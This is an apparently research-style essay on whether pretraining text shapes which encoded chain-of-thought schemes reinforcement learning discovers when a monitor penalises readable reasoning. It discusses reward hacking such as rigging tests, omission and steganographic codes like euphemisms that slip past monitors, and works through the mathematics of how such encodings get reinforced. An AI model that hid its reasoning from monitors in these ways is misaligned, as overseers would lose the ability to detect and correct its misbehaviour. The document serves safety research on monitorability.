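# Does pretraining text determine which hidden encodings reinforcement learning finds?

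## Two explanations of encoded reasoning, and a third that joins them

Encoded reasoning is written reasoning that a language model uses to reach its answer but whose meaning an ordinary reader would miss or mistake. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers check it, mostly by machine, for signs of misbehaviour, a check that encoding would defeat. Researchers have proposed two sources of encoded reasoning. One is training that penalises a model for reasoning that a reader can follow. The other is published text, which describes both ciphers and the monitors that a cipher might get past. A third proposal, which combines these, is that training can reward only what a model happens to write, and that this depends largely on the text it learned from.

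### How models come to reason in writing

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next in the text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) built modest research models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each, and even these went through 500 billion tokens in pretraining.

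Pretraining produces a base model, which takes the start of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the document and repeats. The resulting continuation is called a sample. Because the draws are random, the same question gets different continuations on different tries. Some kinds of continuation appear often, some once in ten thousand tries, and some so rarely that nobody will ever see one. Much of the argument over encodings depends on these rates.

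Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model samples several attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and training changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. A computer can grade problems with checkable answers, such as a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests. The grade usually covers only the outcome. As the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) points out in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, everything in a successful attempt therefore becomes slightly more likely, including parts that contributed nothing. If a model needlessly repeats a word after a good step in a successful attempt, RL reinforces the repetition along with the step.

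A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence while producing one token, so when a hard problem takes enough steps, the reasoning has to pass through the written text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare this text to working memory. In principle a model could use that memory in any code, but they argue that pretraining leaves a strong "natural language prior", meaning that models tend to use the words of a chain of thought much as people use them.

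This is why developers monitor the chain of thought. A monitor is a person, program or model that reads it for signs of misbehaviour. A common target is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model told to repair a program might edit the tests so that they pass regardless of what the program does. Finding that edit among thousands of lines of code is slow, but the model may have written its plan in plain English beforehand. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example. OpenAI treats such monitoring as one defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review.

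That layer has become less secure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's September 2026 statement that its model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors and could complete many more tasks with no chain of thought. The paper also cites OpenAI's view that its monitoring system would probably have caught its AI agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face hacking incident if the system had been running.

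### Encoding, omission and text that is hard to read

Suppose a model is about to rig the tests as just described. If it writes "I will change the test so that it always passes", any competent monitor will flag it. If it writes "I will tidy the fixtures", and it has come to use "tidy" to mean "rig", the reasoning is encoded. If it writes only about the real bug and then edits the test, that is omission, which means leaving a consideration out of the chain of thought while still acting on it. And if it writes a page of clipped, repetitive half-English, a reader may be unable to follow the reasoning even if nothing is encoded.

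People often call both ciphers and silence "obfuscation", but the difference matters for the question of where encodings come from. A model could have picked up a cipher from text, but it needs no vocabulary to stay silent.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) defines encoded reasoning as progress towards the answer that depends on conventions beyond normal meaning. The convention may give words new meanings, as when innocuous function words stand for arithmetic operations, or use the surface of the text, as when spacing or punctuation encodes digits. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for calling reasoning steganography (hidden writing). The monitor must be unable to detect the reasoning, and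 the reasoning must be load-bearing, meaning that the model uses those particular tokens to solve the task. Whether the first condition is met depends on the monitor. A swapped word can get past a filter that searches for forbidden strings and still be obvious to a person, so a result obtained against such a filter is weaker evidence about encodings that would fool a careful reader. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, and *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an early essay on the subject, explicitly distinguishes steganography from intent to deceive.

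The load-bearing condition suggests a test. Reword the chain of thought so that its ordinary meaning stays the same, give it back to the model, and see whether the model still reaches its answer. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ be the probability of the answer after the original text and $p_{\text{para}}$ the probability after the reworded text. Liu and colleagues compute

$$\text{Para} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})}.$$

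A score near 0 means the wording made little difference, and a score near −1 means the answer depended heavily on it. For example, if rewording cuts the probability from 90% to 10%, the score is about −0.91.

Omission can easily pass this test because the missing consideration was never in the wording. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a measurement that detects it. The paper scores legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) separately from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output). Omission lowers coverage but may leave legibility perfect, while garbled text lowers legibility. An encoding in fluent prose would look legible and would show up, if at all, as a gap in coverage.

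1a3orn lists six possible causes of hard-to-read text: a new and more efficient language, accidental habits that RL reinforced, filler that breaks a repetitive line of reasoning, deliberate obfuscation, random drift, and clashes between learned routines. Of these, only deliberate obfuscation involves hiding anything. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy by AI safety researchers, likewise separates unfamiliar language, which it labels linguistic drift, from steganography, where the text looks monitorable but carries an additional meaning. If a model reasons in a private language, however, its text is both hard to read and, by the definition above, encoded. Removing that text should badly hurt the model's performance, while removing an accidental habit should have little effect. Rewording is a less useful test here, because a paraphraser who cannot read the text cannot preserve its meaning.

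### Penalties as the cause

Monitor pressure is any training reward or penalty that depends on what a monitor sees in the chain of thought. Developers have ordinary reasons to apply it. Users may see the reasoning and dislike it, or a developer may hope that suppressing talk of cheating will suppress cheating. Skaf and colleagues write the resulting reward as

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{CoT}},$$

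where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{CoT}}$ is the penalty for what the monitor finds. Take a task that the model can pass only by cheating, and a penalty of 0.5. An honest failure earns 0. Cheating with readable reasoning earns 0.5, and cheating with reasoning that the monitor misses earns 1. RL moves the model towards the last of these, so the cheating stays and the evidence of it goes. OpenAI drew the practical conclusion in 2025 and advised developers against strong pressure on the chain of thought.

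Encoding and omission both escape the penalty, so the sum does not by itself favour encoding. Encoding has the advantage only where the model needs written steps to earn the task reward. Korbak and colleagues also describe a weaker pressure that developers may apply unintentionally. Training that makes final answers look good can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

In its pure form, the penalty explanation makes pretraining text irrelevant. Skaf and colleagues acknowledge that encoded reasoning seldom appears in existing datasets, but reply that RL rewards performance, not imitation. On this view, training will find an encoding if using one increases the total reward after penalties. But that total only ranks strategies the model has already tried. It doesn't explain how a model first comes to write an encoded chain of thought, before there is any encoded reasoning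 to reward.

### Published text as the cause

The other explanation starts with pretraining text. In *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads To CoT Obfuscation*, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) asked whether models that learn during pretraining that their chain of thought is monitored will obscure it. They suggest this could happen through out-of-context learning, in which a model acts on a statement from its training text without being given the statement again. More generally, Tice and colleagues argue that writing about AI shifts a model's "alignment prior", the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when it plays a given persona. Pretraining text already includes fiction about rogue machines and technical papers on reward hacking and scheming.

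Haskins and colleagues conclude that a model with both the means and the motive can obscure its reasoning with no penalty in training and no instruction to do so. The means is control over the chain of thought, the ability to reshape its reasoning under a constraint, and the motive is knowledge of the monitor. They present this as possible rather than likely in today's models, because their method exposes a model to far more concentrated material about monitoring than ordinary pretraining would.

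Their account also has a gap. Knowing about a monitor gives a model a reason to omit a subject from its reasoning. To encode the subject instead, the model must also learn a code from the text, or at least learn how to use one. The text explanation therefore makes two separate claims, that models learn about monitors from text and that they learn codes from text, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

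### The joint proposal as three claims

The two explanations complement each other because penalties make an encoding advantageous and pretraining text makes it easier for RL to find. The closest thing to a published statement of this combined view is a comment by 1a3orn, responding to a reader's suggestion that a model might hide information in its choice between near-synonyms such as "firm" and "robust". 1a3orn argued that those words already differ in meaning, and that if RL mostly magnifies patterns a model already has, one would expect the model to keep using the words with their existing meanings. 1a3orn's argument is reassuring in this case, but the same premise can also support concern, because the patterns a model already has may include ciphers, euphemisms and private jargon.

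Spelled out, the joint proposal makes three claims:

1. RL reinforces only what the model samples.
2. Pretraining text sets what the model samples.
3. Pretraining text therefore shapes which encoding appears under monitor pressure.

The claim that RL reinforces only what the model samples is close to a truism for any single training step, since an attempt that never occurs cannot be rewarded. It is a substantive claim when applied to a whole training run. A base model's seed set is the set of behaviours it samples often enough for RL to find and reward. An encoding that appears once in ten thousand attempts will appear about a hundred times in a run of a million attempts, while one that appears once in a trillion has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at all. However, RL changes these rates during training. A base model may never sample a whole strategy but still sample parts of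 it. Suppose two parts each appear independently in one attempt in a thousand, so that both appear together in one in a million. If RL rewards each part separately until it appears in one attempt in ten, both appear together in one in a hundred.

It would count against the claim if a model learned an encoding in RL that its base model did not produce, whole or in parts, in any feasible number of samples. Whoever runs such a test has to specify beforehand what counts as a part. If single letters count, every code is made of parts the base model can produce, and no result could refute the claim. Researchers still dispute whether RL takes models beyond what their base models can do.

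Several things besides pretraining text could explain which encodings a model samples, including its size, how its tokenizer splits text, the wording of the prompt and any training on example answers before RL. A model might also assemble a code it has never read from general skills such as substitution and counting. The claim about text would be doubtful if base models trained on text with very different amounts of encoded writing sampled encodings at the same rate, or if models handled codes that are common in text no better than codes that are absent from it.

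The last claim could fail even if the other two hold. A base model may sample dozens of workable encodings, in which case the monitor's blind spots would determine which one is reinforced. For example, if the monitor recognises every familiar cipher, only unfamiliar ones would be left to reward. Training might also favour omission so regularly that encodings rarely arise. The direct test is to change the pretraining text while keeping the penalty fixed. If the same encoding still appears, or if repeated runs from one base model produce unrelated encodings, the text does not determine which encoding emerges. The pure penalty explanation predicts that changing the text will make no difference, whereas the pure text explanation predicts encodings even when the penalty is zero.

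The answer affects what researchers should publish about new encodings and monitors, since their work may end up in the next model's pretraining text. Haskins and colleagues already suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of that text. If penalties alone produce encodings, withholding such work protects nobody and keeps it from the people who build monitors. If text alone is enough, what others publish can lead a model to encode its reasoning even when its developer never penalises a chain of thought. If the danger comes from text and penalties together, as the joint proposal holds, detailed instructions for a code that models seldom write by themselves would deserve more caution than a discussion of one they already write freely.

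## What the mathematics of reinforcement learning allows it to reach

In its simplest form, the claim that RL reinforces only what a model samples is a theorem. Under a common training objective, an answer that has zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward. This rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every string some probability. The number of samples in a training run is a much tighter limit, though RL can reach rarer strategies when their parts earn reward separately.

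### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward. It charges the model for moving away from the probabilities of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. Fix one prompt, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of writing $y$, where $y$ includes both the chain of thought and the answer. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for $y$ and $\pi(y)$ its probability after training. Training then tries to maximise

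$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible $\pi$. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, and set the result to zero:

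$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every $y$, rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is the old one times an exponential of the reward, rescaled. If $\pi_0(y)$ is zero, $\pi^*(y)$ is zero too, however large the reward. The penalty itself enforces this. As *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes, the KL divergence stays finite only if the trained model gives zero probability to everything that the reference model does.

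### Zero and nearly zero

Language models turn their internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs an exact zero. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that every string is therefore technically possible, but many are so improbable that they will never be sampled in training. Read literally, the theorem implies that a base model that cannot write a code will never learn one through RL. Wu, Xuan and colleagues replace this sharp boundary with a threshold that depends on how many samples one can draw.

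Sampling software can reintroduce exact zero probabilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran RL on a small model and let it choose only among its five most probable tokens at each step. With this limit, a code that needs the sixth most probable token at any point cannot appear until training on other samples has moved that token into the top five.

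The usual measure of what a model can reach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The same formula works for any behaviour, including the use of a particular code. When $p$ is small, it takes about $1/p$ samples for a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour once, and about $3/p$ for a 95% chance.

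A behaviour that never appears in a sample of a base model's outputs may still occur at a low rate. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 samples contain no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. A behaviour with that rate would appear more than 350 times in a training run of a million samples. So a base model can produce an encoding too rarely for it to show up in thousands of samples, but often enough for RL to find it. Establishing that RL produced something the base model lacked would require roughly as many samples from the base model as the training run used.

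In the February 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues argued for a firmer limit. They proved that, for one simplified kind of update, $K$ updates of step size $\eta$ can multiply the probability of a $T$-token sequence by at most $e^{2\eta TK}$. They concluded that a negligible probability stays negligible, but I don't think the bound supports that.

With a step size of 0.001, 100 tokens and 100 updates, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, enough to raise a sequence's probability from one in 10 million to nearly 1. A later version of the paper omits this argument.

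### Two notations that earn the same reward

Suppose a model can write its intermediate steps in either of two notations, A and B, which work equally well and attract no penalty. The base model uses A in 1 sample in 1,000 and B in 1 sample in 10 million. In a run of 100,000 samples, A should appear about 100 times, and the chance that it never appears is below 1 in $10^{43}$. The chance that B appears even once is

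$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{100{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

In 99 runs out of 100, then, RL has no instance of B to reward.

Even with unlimited samples, the KL penalty would preserve A's lead. Dividing the optimum for A by the optimum for B gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

With equal rewards the exponential is 1, so the ratio stays at 10,000 to 1. For B to become as likely as A, its reward must be higher by $\beta\ln 10{,}000$, or about $9.2\beta$. Wu and colleagues prove that in tasks with right and wrong answers, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their ratios don't change either.

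The strength of this protection depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the base model favours A over B by 10,000 to 1, and a monitor that always catches A and never catches B imposes a penalty of 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty multiplies B's odds relative to A by $e^5$, or about 148, and A still leads by 67 to 1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 22,000, and B leads by about 2 to 1. Abdulsalam and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001. Their algorithm also rescales rewards, so the comparison is loose, but at that value a reward difference of less than 0.01 would cancel A's initial lead. With a coefficient this small, the optimum strongly favours B, and the base model's probabilities matter mainly because they determine whether the run ever samples B.

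Some training schemes weaken the anchor further by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* analyses such training. If every round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $m$ rounds B needs a reward advantage of only $9.2\beta/m$ to catch up. But if the rewards are exactly equal, the ratio of the probabilities stays the same however many rounds are run.

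With no KL penalty at all, the objective is indifferent between A and B, and the outcome depends on how training gets there. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the tendency to settle on a single outcome to the practice of maximising average reward, a tendency that a KL penalty merely opposes. The simplest case is a model with one adjustable score per notation. Working through the gradient, A's score pulls away from B's at a rate proportional to

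$$(\pi(A)-\pi(B))\,(r-\bar r),$$

where $r$ is the reward that both notations earn and $\bar r$ is the current average. As long as both do better than average, the more common notation extends its lead. In this case, dropping the penalty increases the advantage that A got from pretraining.

The same arithmetic applies to omission. If a base model omits an incriminating thought from its reasoning in 1 sample in 10 and encodes it in 1 in 100,000, omission starts out 10,000 times as likely. At the optimum, encoding becomes more likely than omission only if its reward is at least $9.2\beta$ higher, for instance because it lets the model solve problems that it cannot solve without writing the thought down.

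### What a single update reinforces

The optimum is where training would end up if it ran perfectly. Actual training moves in small steps. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, chooses these steps by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Abdulsalam and colleagues work out how GRPO affects any feature that an attempt either has or lacks, such as the use of a certain notation.

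Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts, of which $n$ succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is $n/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(G-n)}/G$. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that each success gets the weight $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. Let $s^+$ be the feature's share among successes, meaning the fraction of successful attempts that have it, and $s^-$ its share among failures. The feature then occurs in $ns^+$ successes and $(G-n)s^-$ failures. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the two gives a total weight of

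$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\,(s^+ - s^-).$$

Whether GRPO makes a notation more or less likely depends only on whether the notation appears in a larger share of the successful attempts or of the failed ones. For example, suppose two of eight attempts succeed. If a notation appears in both successes and three of the six failures, its shares are 100% and 50%, so GRPO makes it more likely. If it appears in one success and three failures, both shares are 50% and the net push is zero.

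This qualifies 1a3orn's point that RL reinforces useless parts of successful attempts. A useless habit can be reinforced by chance in any one group, but if it is equally common in failures, the changes to its probability tend to cancel over many groups. The derivation leaves out the KL penalty and some details of the algorithm, so it gives the direction of the change but not its exact size.

If a notation never appears, $s^+$ and $s^-$ are both zero, so the push is also zero. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls insufficient exploration a key bottleneck for this reason. The notation's probability may still change indirectly, in a way the formula doesn't capture, because all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights. For example, rewarding one substitution code might make a similar one more likely.

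The formula also implies that RL reinforces a rare notation most strongly where the usual notations fail. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight uses a rare notation and succeeds. Its weight is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, if the other seven attempts fail, but only about 0.4 if six of those seven succeed. If all eight succeed, the weight is zero. A monitor that turns attempts in familiar notations into failures therefore strengthens the reinforcement of a successful rare notation, though the model still has to sample that notation first.

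### How the sampling cost depends on the base model

A cleverer algorithm might search for rare strategies instead of waiting for them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much this could help. They measure a base model's coverage by the largest factor by which the optimum raises the probability of any answer,

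$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

so a large $C$ means poor coverage. They found that active exploration can keep down the number of answers that someone has to grade, even when coverage is poor. It cannot do the same for computation. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework has to draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C$, up to a ceiling set by $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.

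For example, suppose notation B earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimum raises B's probability from 1 in 10 million to about 98%, so $C$ is nearly 10 million. At $\beta = 0.1$, $C$ is only about 22,000, but the optimum raises B's probability to just 0.2%. The stronger penalty makes the optimum easier to reach because it requires a much smaller increase in B's probability.

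In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) reach a compatible result for training that grades only the final response. If the base model assigns probability $\alpha$ to the correct response, the number of graded attempts needed grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. When the base model does little better than guessing, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the response, and they prove that no other learner with the same information can do substantially better in the worst case.

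Both sets of results concern simplified models in which training adjusts only a final layer. Real RL also changes the model's internal features, so the theorems do not strictly bound it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also assume that each problem has exactly one correct response, whereas many different codes might get a model past a monitor. If there were 100,000 workable codes, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million per sample, the model would use one of them in 1 sample in 100. A run of 100,000 samples would contain about 1,000 encoded attempts, although any particular code would probably be missing. RL could then find an encoding easily, but which one it found would depend largely on chance.

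Coverage also connects sampling to pretraining text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the best, and that a model trained to predict text tends to inherit coverage from that text. They see little hope of good coverage on a task that the training text does not cover. This gives theoretical support to the claim that pretraining text determines what a model samples. However, for methods like GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their analysis also assumes that the model can represent the distribution of its training text, so it offers little evidence about codes that a model might assemble from unrelated skills.

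Their simplest example is an event so rare that the training data may not contain it. An event that occurs in one in a million documents has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a corpus of a million documents. A model that only counted frequencies would then give it zero probability. A neural network can do better by generalising from similar text, but how much better has to be measured. Better overall prediction also doesn't guarantee better coverage of rare behaviour. In a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's average fit to the text could keep improving while its coverage got worse.

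### Strategies built from parts

All of these waiting times assume that a strategy earns nothing until it is complete. Suppose instead that an encoding has three ingredients. The model has to replace a telltale word, use the replacement consistently, and still reason correctly with it. If each ingredient appears in 5% of samples, independently of the others, all three appear together in

$$0.05^3 = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

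of samples, so the average wait is 8,000 samples. Now suppose that each ingredient earns some reward by itself and that training keeps it once it has appeared. The average wait for each is 20 samples, and the whole encoding takes about 60.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that when training can check the response after every token, the amount of training needed no longer grows exponentially with the response's length. With ten options at each of six steps and a base model that guesses at random, the part that depends on length falls from a million ($10^6$) to 60 ($6\times 10$).

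The figure of 60 is optimistic, because one reward does not make an ingredient permanent. But partial progress helps a lot. When each ingredient appears in 50% of samples, the combination appears in 1 sample in 8.

This route depends on intermediate steps being rewarded. If a monitor scores suspicion from 0 to 10, replacing a single word may raise the reward, since the score drops a little. If the monitor flags any trace of the plan, replacing one word out of five doesn't raise the reward. The type of cipher matters too, because a model can introduce euphemisms one at a time, but a half-applied letter-substitution cipher may ruin the reasoning without hiding it. Easier problems can also provide the intermediate rewards, if one ingredient is enough to solve them.

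Pretraining text may matter here by making the ingredients of an encoding tend to occur together, even if none of them is common. For example, if the first of three ingredients appears in 5% of samples, and each of the other two follows half the time once the previous one is present, the whole encoding appears in 1 sample in 80.

There is evidence that RL can build strategies like this. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model on a symbol-rewriting task. Before RL it never solved the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging steps it already knew into shortcuts. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that occasional problems become solvable only after RL because training makes partly reliable skills work together more reliably.

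### What "seed" can mean

The claim that a base model already contains the seed of an encoding may mean that it contains the whole scheme. The base model would then sometimes write the complete code without being asked, and how often it writes each code before RL should predict which one RL finds among those that a monitor misses equally often. Repeated runs from the same base model should tend to produce the same code, and removing that code from the pretraining text should make it much rarer. A code that emerged during RL but never appeared in as many base model samples as the training run used would be evidence against this reading.

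If reinforcement learning starts from the parts of a code rather than the whole, the base model may never produce the finished code. Whether the code forms then depends on how often the model produces the parts, how often they occur together, and whether they earn reward before the code is complete. Snapshots of the model during training should show the parts becoming common before the finished code does. Removing descriptions of the finished code from the pretraining text might then have little effect, while withholding reward for partial concealment could prevent the code from forming.

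Reinforcement learning could also start from a general ability to adopt conventions. A model that can follow an arbitrary rule, such as "write *tidy* for *rig*", might pick up a private meaning that arose by chance in one successful attempt. Repeated runs would then tend to produce unrelated codes, depending on chance and on what the monitor misses, and removing any one scheme from the pretraining text would make little difference. Pretraining would still matter because it supplies the general ability, but it would not determine which encoding appears.

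Such an ability probably has limits. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a pretrained language model to simplify logical circuits. In 7 of 9 cases, the model correctly applied one shortcut that training had never required but that closely resembled the ones it had learned. It had 11 opportunities to apply a differently structured shortcut and never did. Researchers could measure the ability directly, without RL, by explaining a newly invented convention to a model and testing how well it reasons in that convention.

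## Experiments in which the pretraining data are fully known

Researchers need to know what a base model could already do before RL to tell whether RL found a finished strategy in it or built one from parts. Sampling from the base model shows only part of this, because a behaviour missing from the samples may be rare rather than absent, and samples do not show whether a behaviour came from the pretraining text. Developers seldom publish that text. For example, many RL studies use the Qwen models, whose developer has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data.

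Some researchers therefore pretrain small models on text they chose or generated. They can then change one part of the text, repeat the same RL and see whether the outcome changes. Others take a released model and teach it invented symbols or functions before RL. They know exactly what they taught it but not which general skills it already had, so their evidence about pretraining is weaker.

### Which format wins

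*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) tested what RL does when a base model already writes in several formats. The team pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical documents plus up to three collections of solved problems. In TinyGSM, each solution is a short Python function that always has the same name. Solutions in OpenMathInstruct1 also use code, but between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in prose. A program could therefore recognise which collection an answer resembled. The team then ran RL on grade-school word problems, mostly with the PPO algorithm, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

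One format usually took over within the first pass through the training problems, and accuracy rose fastest at the same time. The winner depended on both the mixture and the size of the model:

| Solved problems in the pretraining text | Winner at 150 million weights | Winner at 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Prose |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Prose |
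| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

The format that dominated after RL was not always the most common one before it. In the small model pretrained on OpenMathInstruct1 four times, 62% of answers before RL used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used the TinyGSM format, but the TinyGSM format became dominant. In the large model trained on all three collections, prose was the rarest format before RL but became dominant.

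Accuracy predicted the outcome better, since RL usually favoured the format in which the base model was already most accurate. The exception was the large model, which moved to prose even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems correctly in prose. This could help explain the move if accuracy in prose also improved faster during RL.

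The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty helps explain why the initial shares mattered so little. At the coefficient of 0.001 used in most of these runs, a lead of 62 to 28 is equivalent to only $0.001 \times \ln(62/28) \approx 0.0008$ in reward, so an accuracy advantage of less than a tenth of a percentage point would cancel it. This figure is rough because the training software also rescaled rewards. When the team raised the coefficient to 0.01, the small model trained on all three collections still used the TinyGSM format most often but kept writing some answers in prose. Removing the penalty made little difference.

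The formula does not explain what happened when the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the small model's pretraining text, from four repetitions to eight. The base model still wrote the two formats in similar proportions to before, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But this time RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1, and accuracy fell. This is good evidence that pretraining text influences the outcome of RL, and that counting how often the base model writes each format is not a reliable way to predict that outcome.

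RL also settled smaller choices. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around its program descriptions, then converged on one kind during RL. Python accepts both, so this resembles a choice between two notations that earn the same reward.

The algorithm also mattered. In one run with GRPO, the small model seemed to be settling on prose before it switched to TinyGSM, and accuracy dropped during the switch. Another method, expert iteration, collects a model's correct answers and trains the original base model to imitate them. After three rounds, it had produced only a mild preference for TinyGSM.

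However, RL need not settle on a single format. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a released Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic in which invented symbols stood for the numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, and each method suited one kind of problem. The researchers taught some copies of the model one method and others both, then ran RL on longer problems.

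The copy that could use both methods improved from 47% to 96%, mainly because it learned which method to use on which problem. The copy that could use only the forward method went from 57% to 58%. It stayed at about 11% on the problems that called for working backwards, so RL did not discover the missing method, even though that method would have raised the reward considerably. When the team changed the proportions of the two kinds of problem, the share of forward reasoning changed to match.

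If encodings behave like these methods, a model could learn to use one only on tasks where it increases reward. A developer who checked the model's reasoning on other tasks would then see nothing unusual.

### Shortcuts that the training text never contained

In these experiments, RL chose among things the model could already do. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed their symbol-rewriting task so that the familiar method would be too long to work. The task uses a grammar of 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into one or more short strings and each string can contract back into exactly one letter. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, the word *bae* can become *bc* and then *a*.

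The team pretrained a model from scratch on chains of such steps. Each chain started from a random word and applied 5 to 50 randomly chosen expansions and contractions, one at a time. Because a program generated all the text, the researchers know that no chain merged two steps into one.

Each RL problem was made by repeatedly expanding a single letter, and the model had to contract the resulting word back to that letter. The model earned a reward of 1 if its steps were properly written, followed on from one another and ended with the right letter, whether or not each step obeyed the grammar.

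The model could write at most 256 tokens per attempt. At Difficulty 1, the shortest route through ordinary contractions fits within this limit. At Difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and at Difficulty 3 it is two steps too long. The researchers trained the model on these three levels and tested it on five.

Before RL, the model had 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, 16 per difficulty level. It solved 14 of them, or 17.5%. Ten were at Difficulty 1, three at Difficulty 2 and one at Difficulty 3. Problems at Difficulties 4 and 5 became solvable only after RL.

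RL made these problems solvable by building two kinds of shortcut. One merges consecutive steps, so that *bae* becomes *a* directly. The other carries out independent steps at the same time, so that if *dff* contracts to *b* and *ae* contracts to *c*, *dffae* can become *bc* in one step. For roughly the first 5,000 rounds of training, successful attempts consisted mainly of ordinary contractions, which the model was learning to carry out more reliably. Merged steps then became more common and overtook ordinary ones at around round 12,500, and simultaneous steps spread later still. By the end, most of the merged steps the model wrote were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints.

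The RL training problems included none from Difficulties 4 or 5, so RL did not depend on the base model solving a hard problem by luck, even if it could do so once in a million tries. The model could learn shortcuts on easier problems and then apply them to harder ones.

The base model probably wrote some of these shortcuts already. Ordinary steps cannot solve a Difficulty 2 or 3 problem within the limit, so its four successes at those levels must have contained shortcuts, valid or not. The seed set included the ingredients, at least at a low rate, but not complete solutions to the hardest problems.

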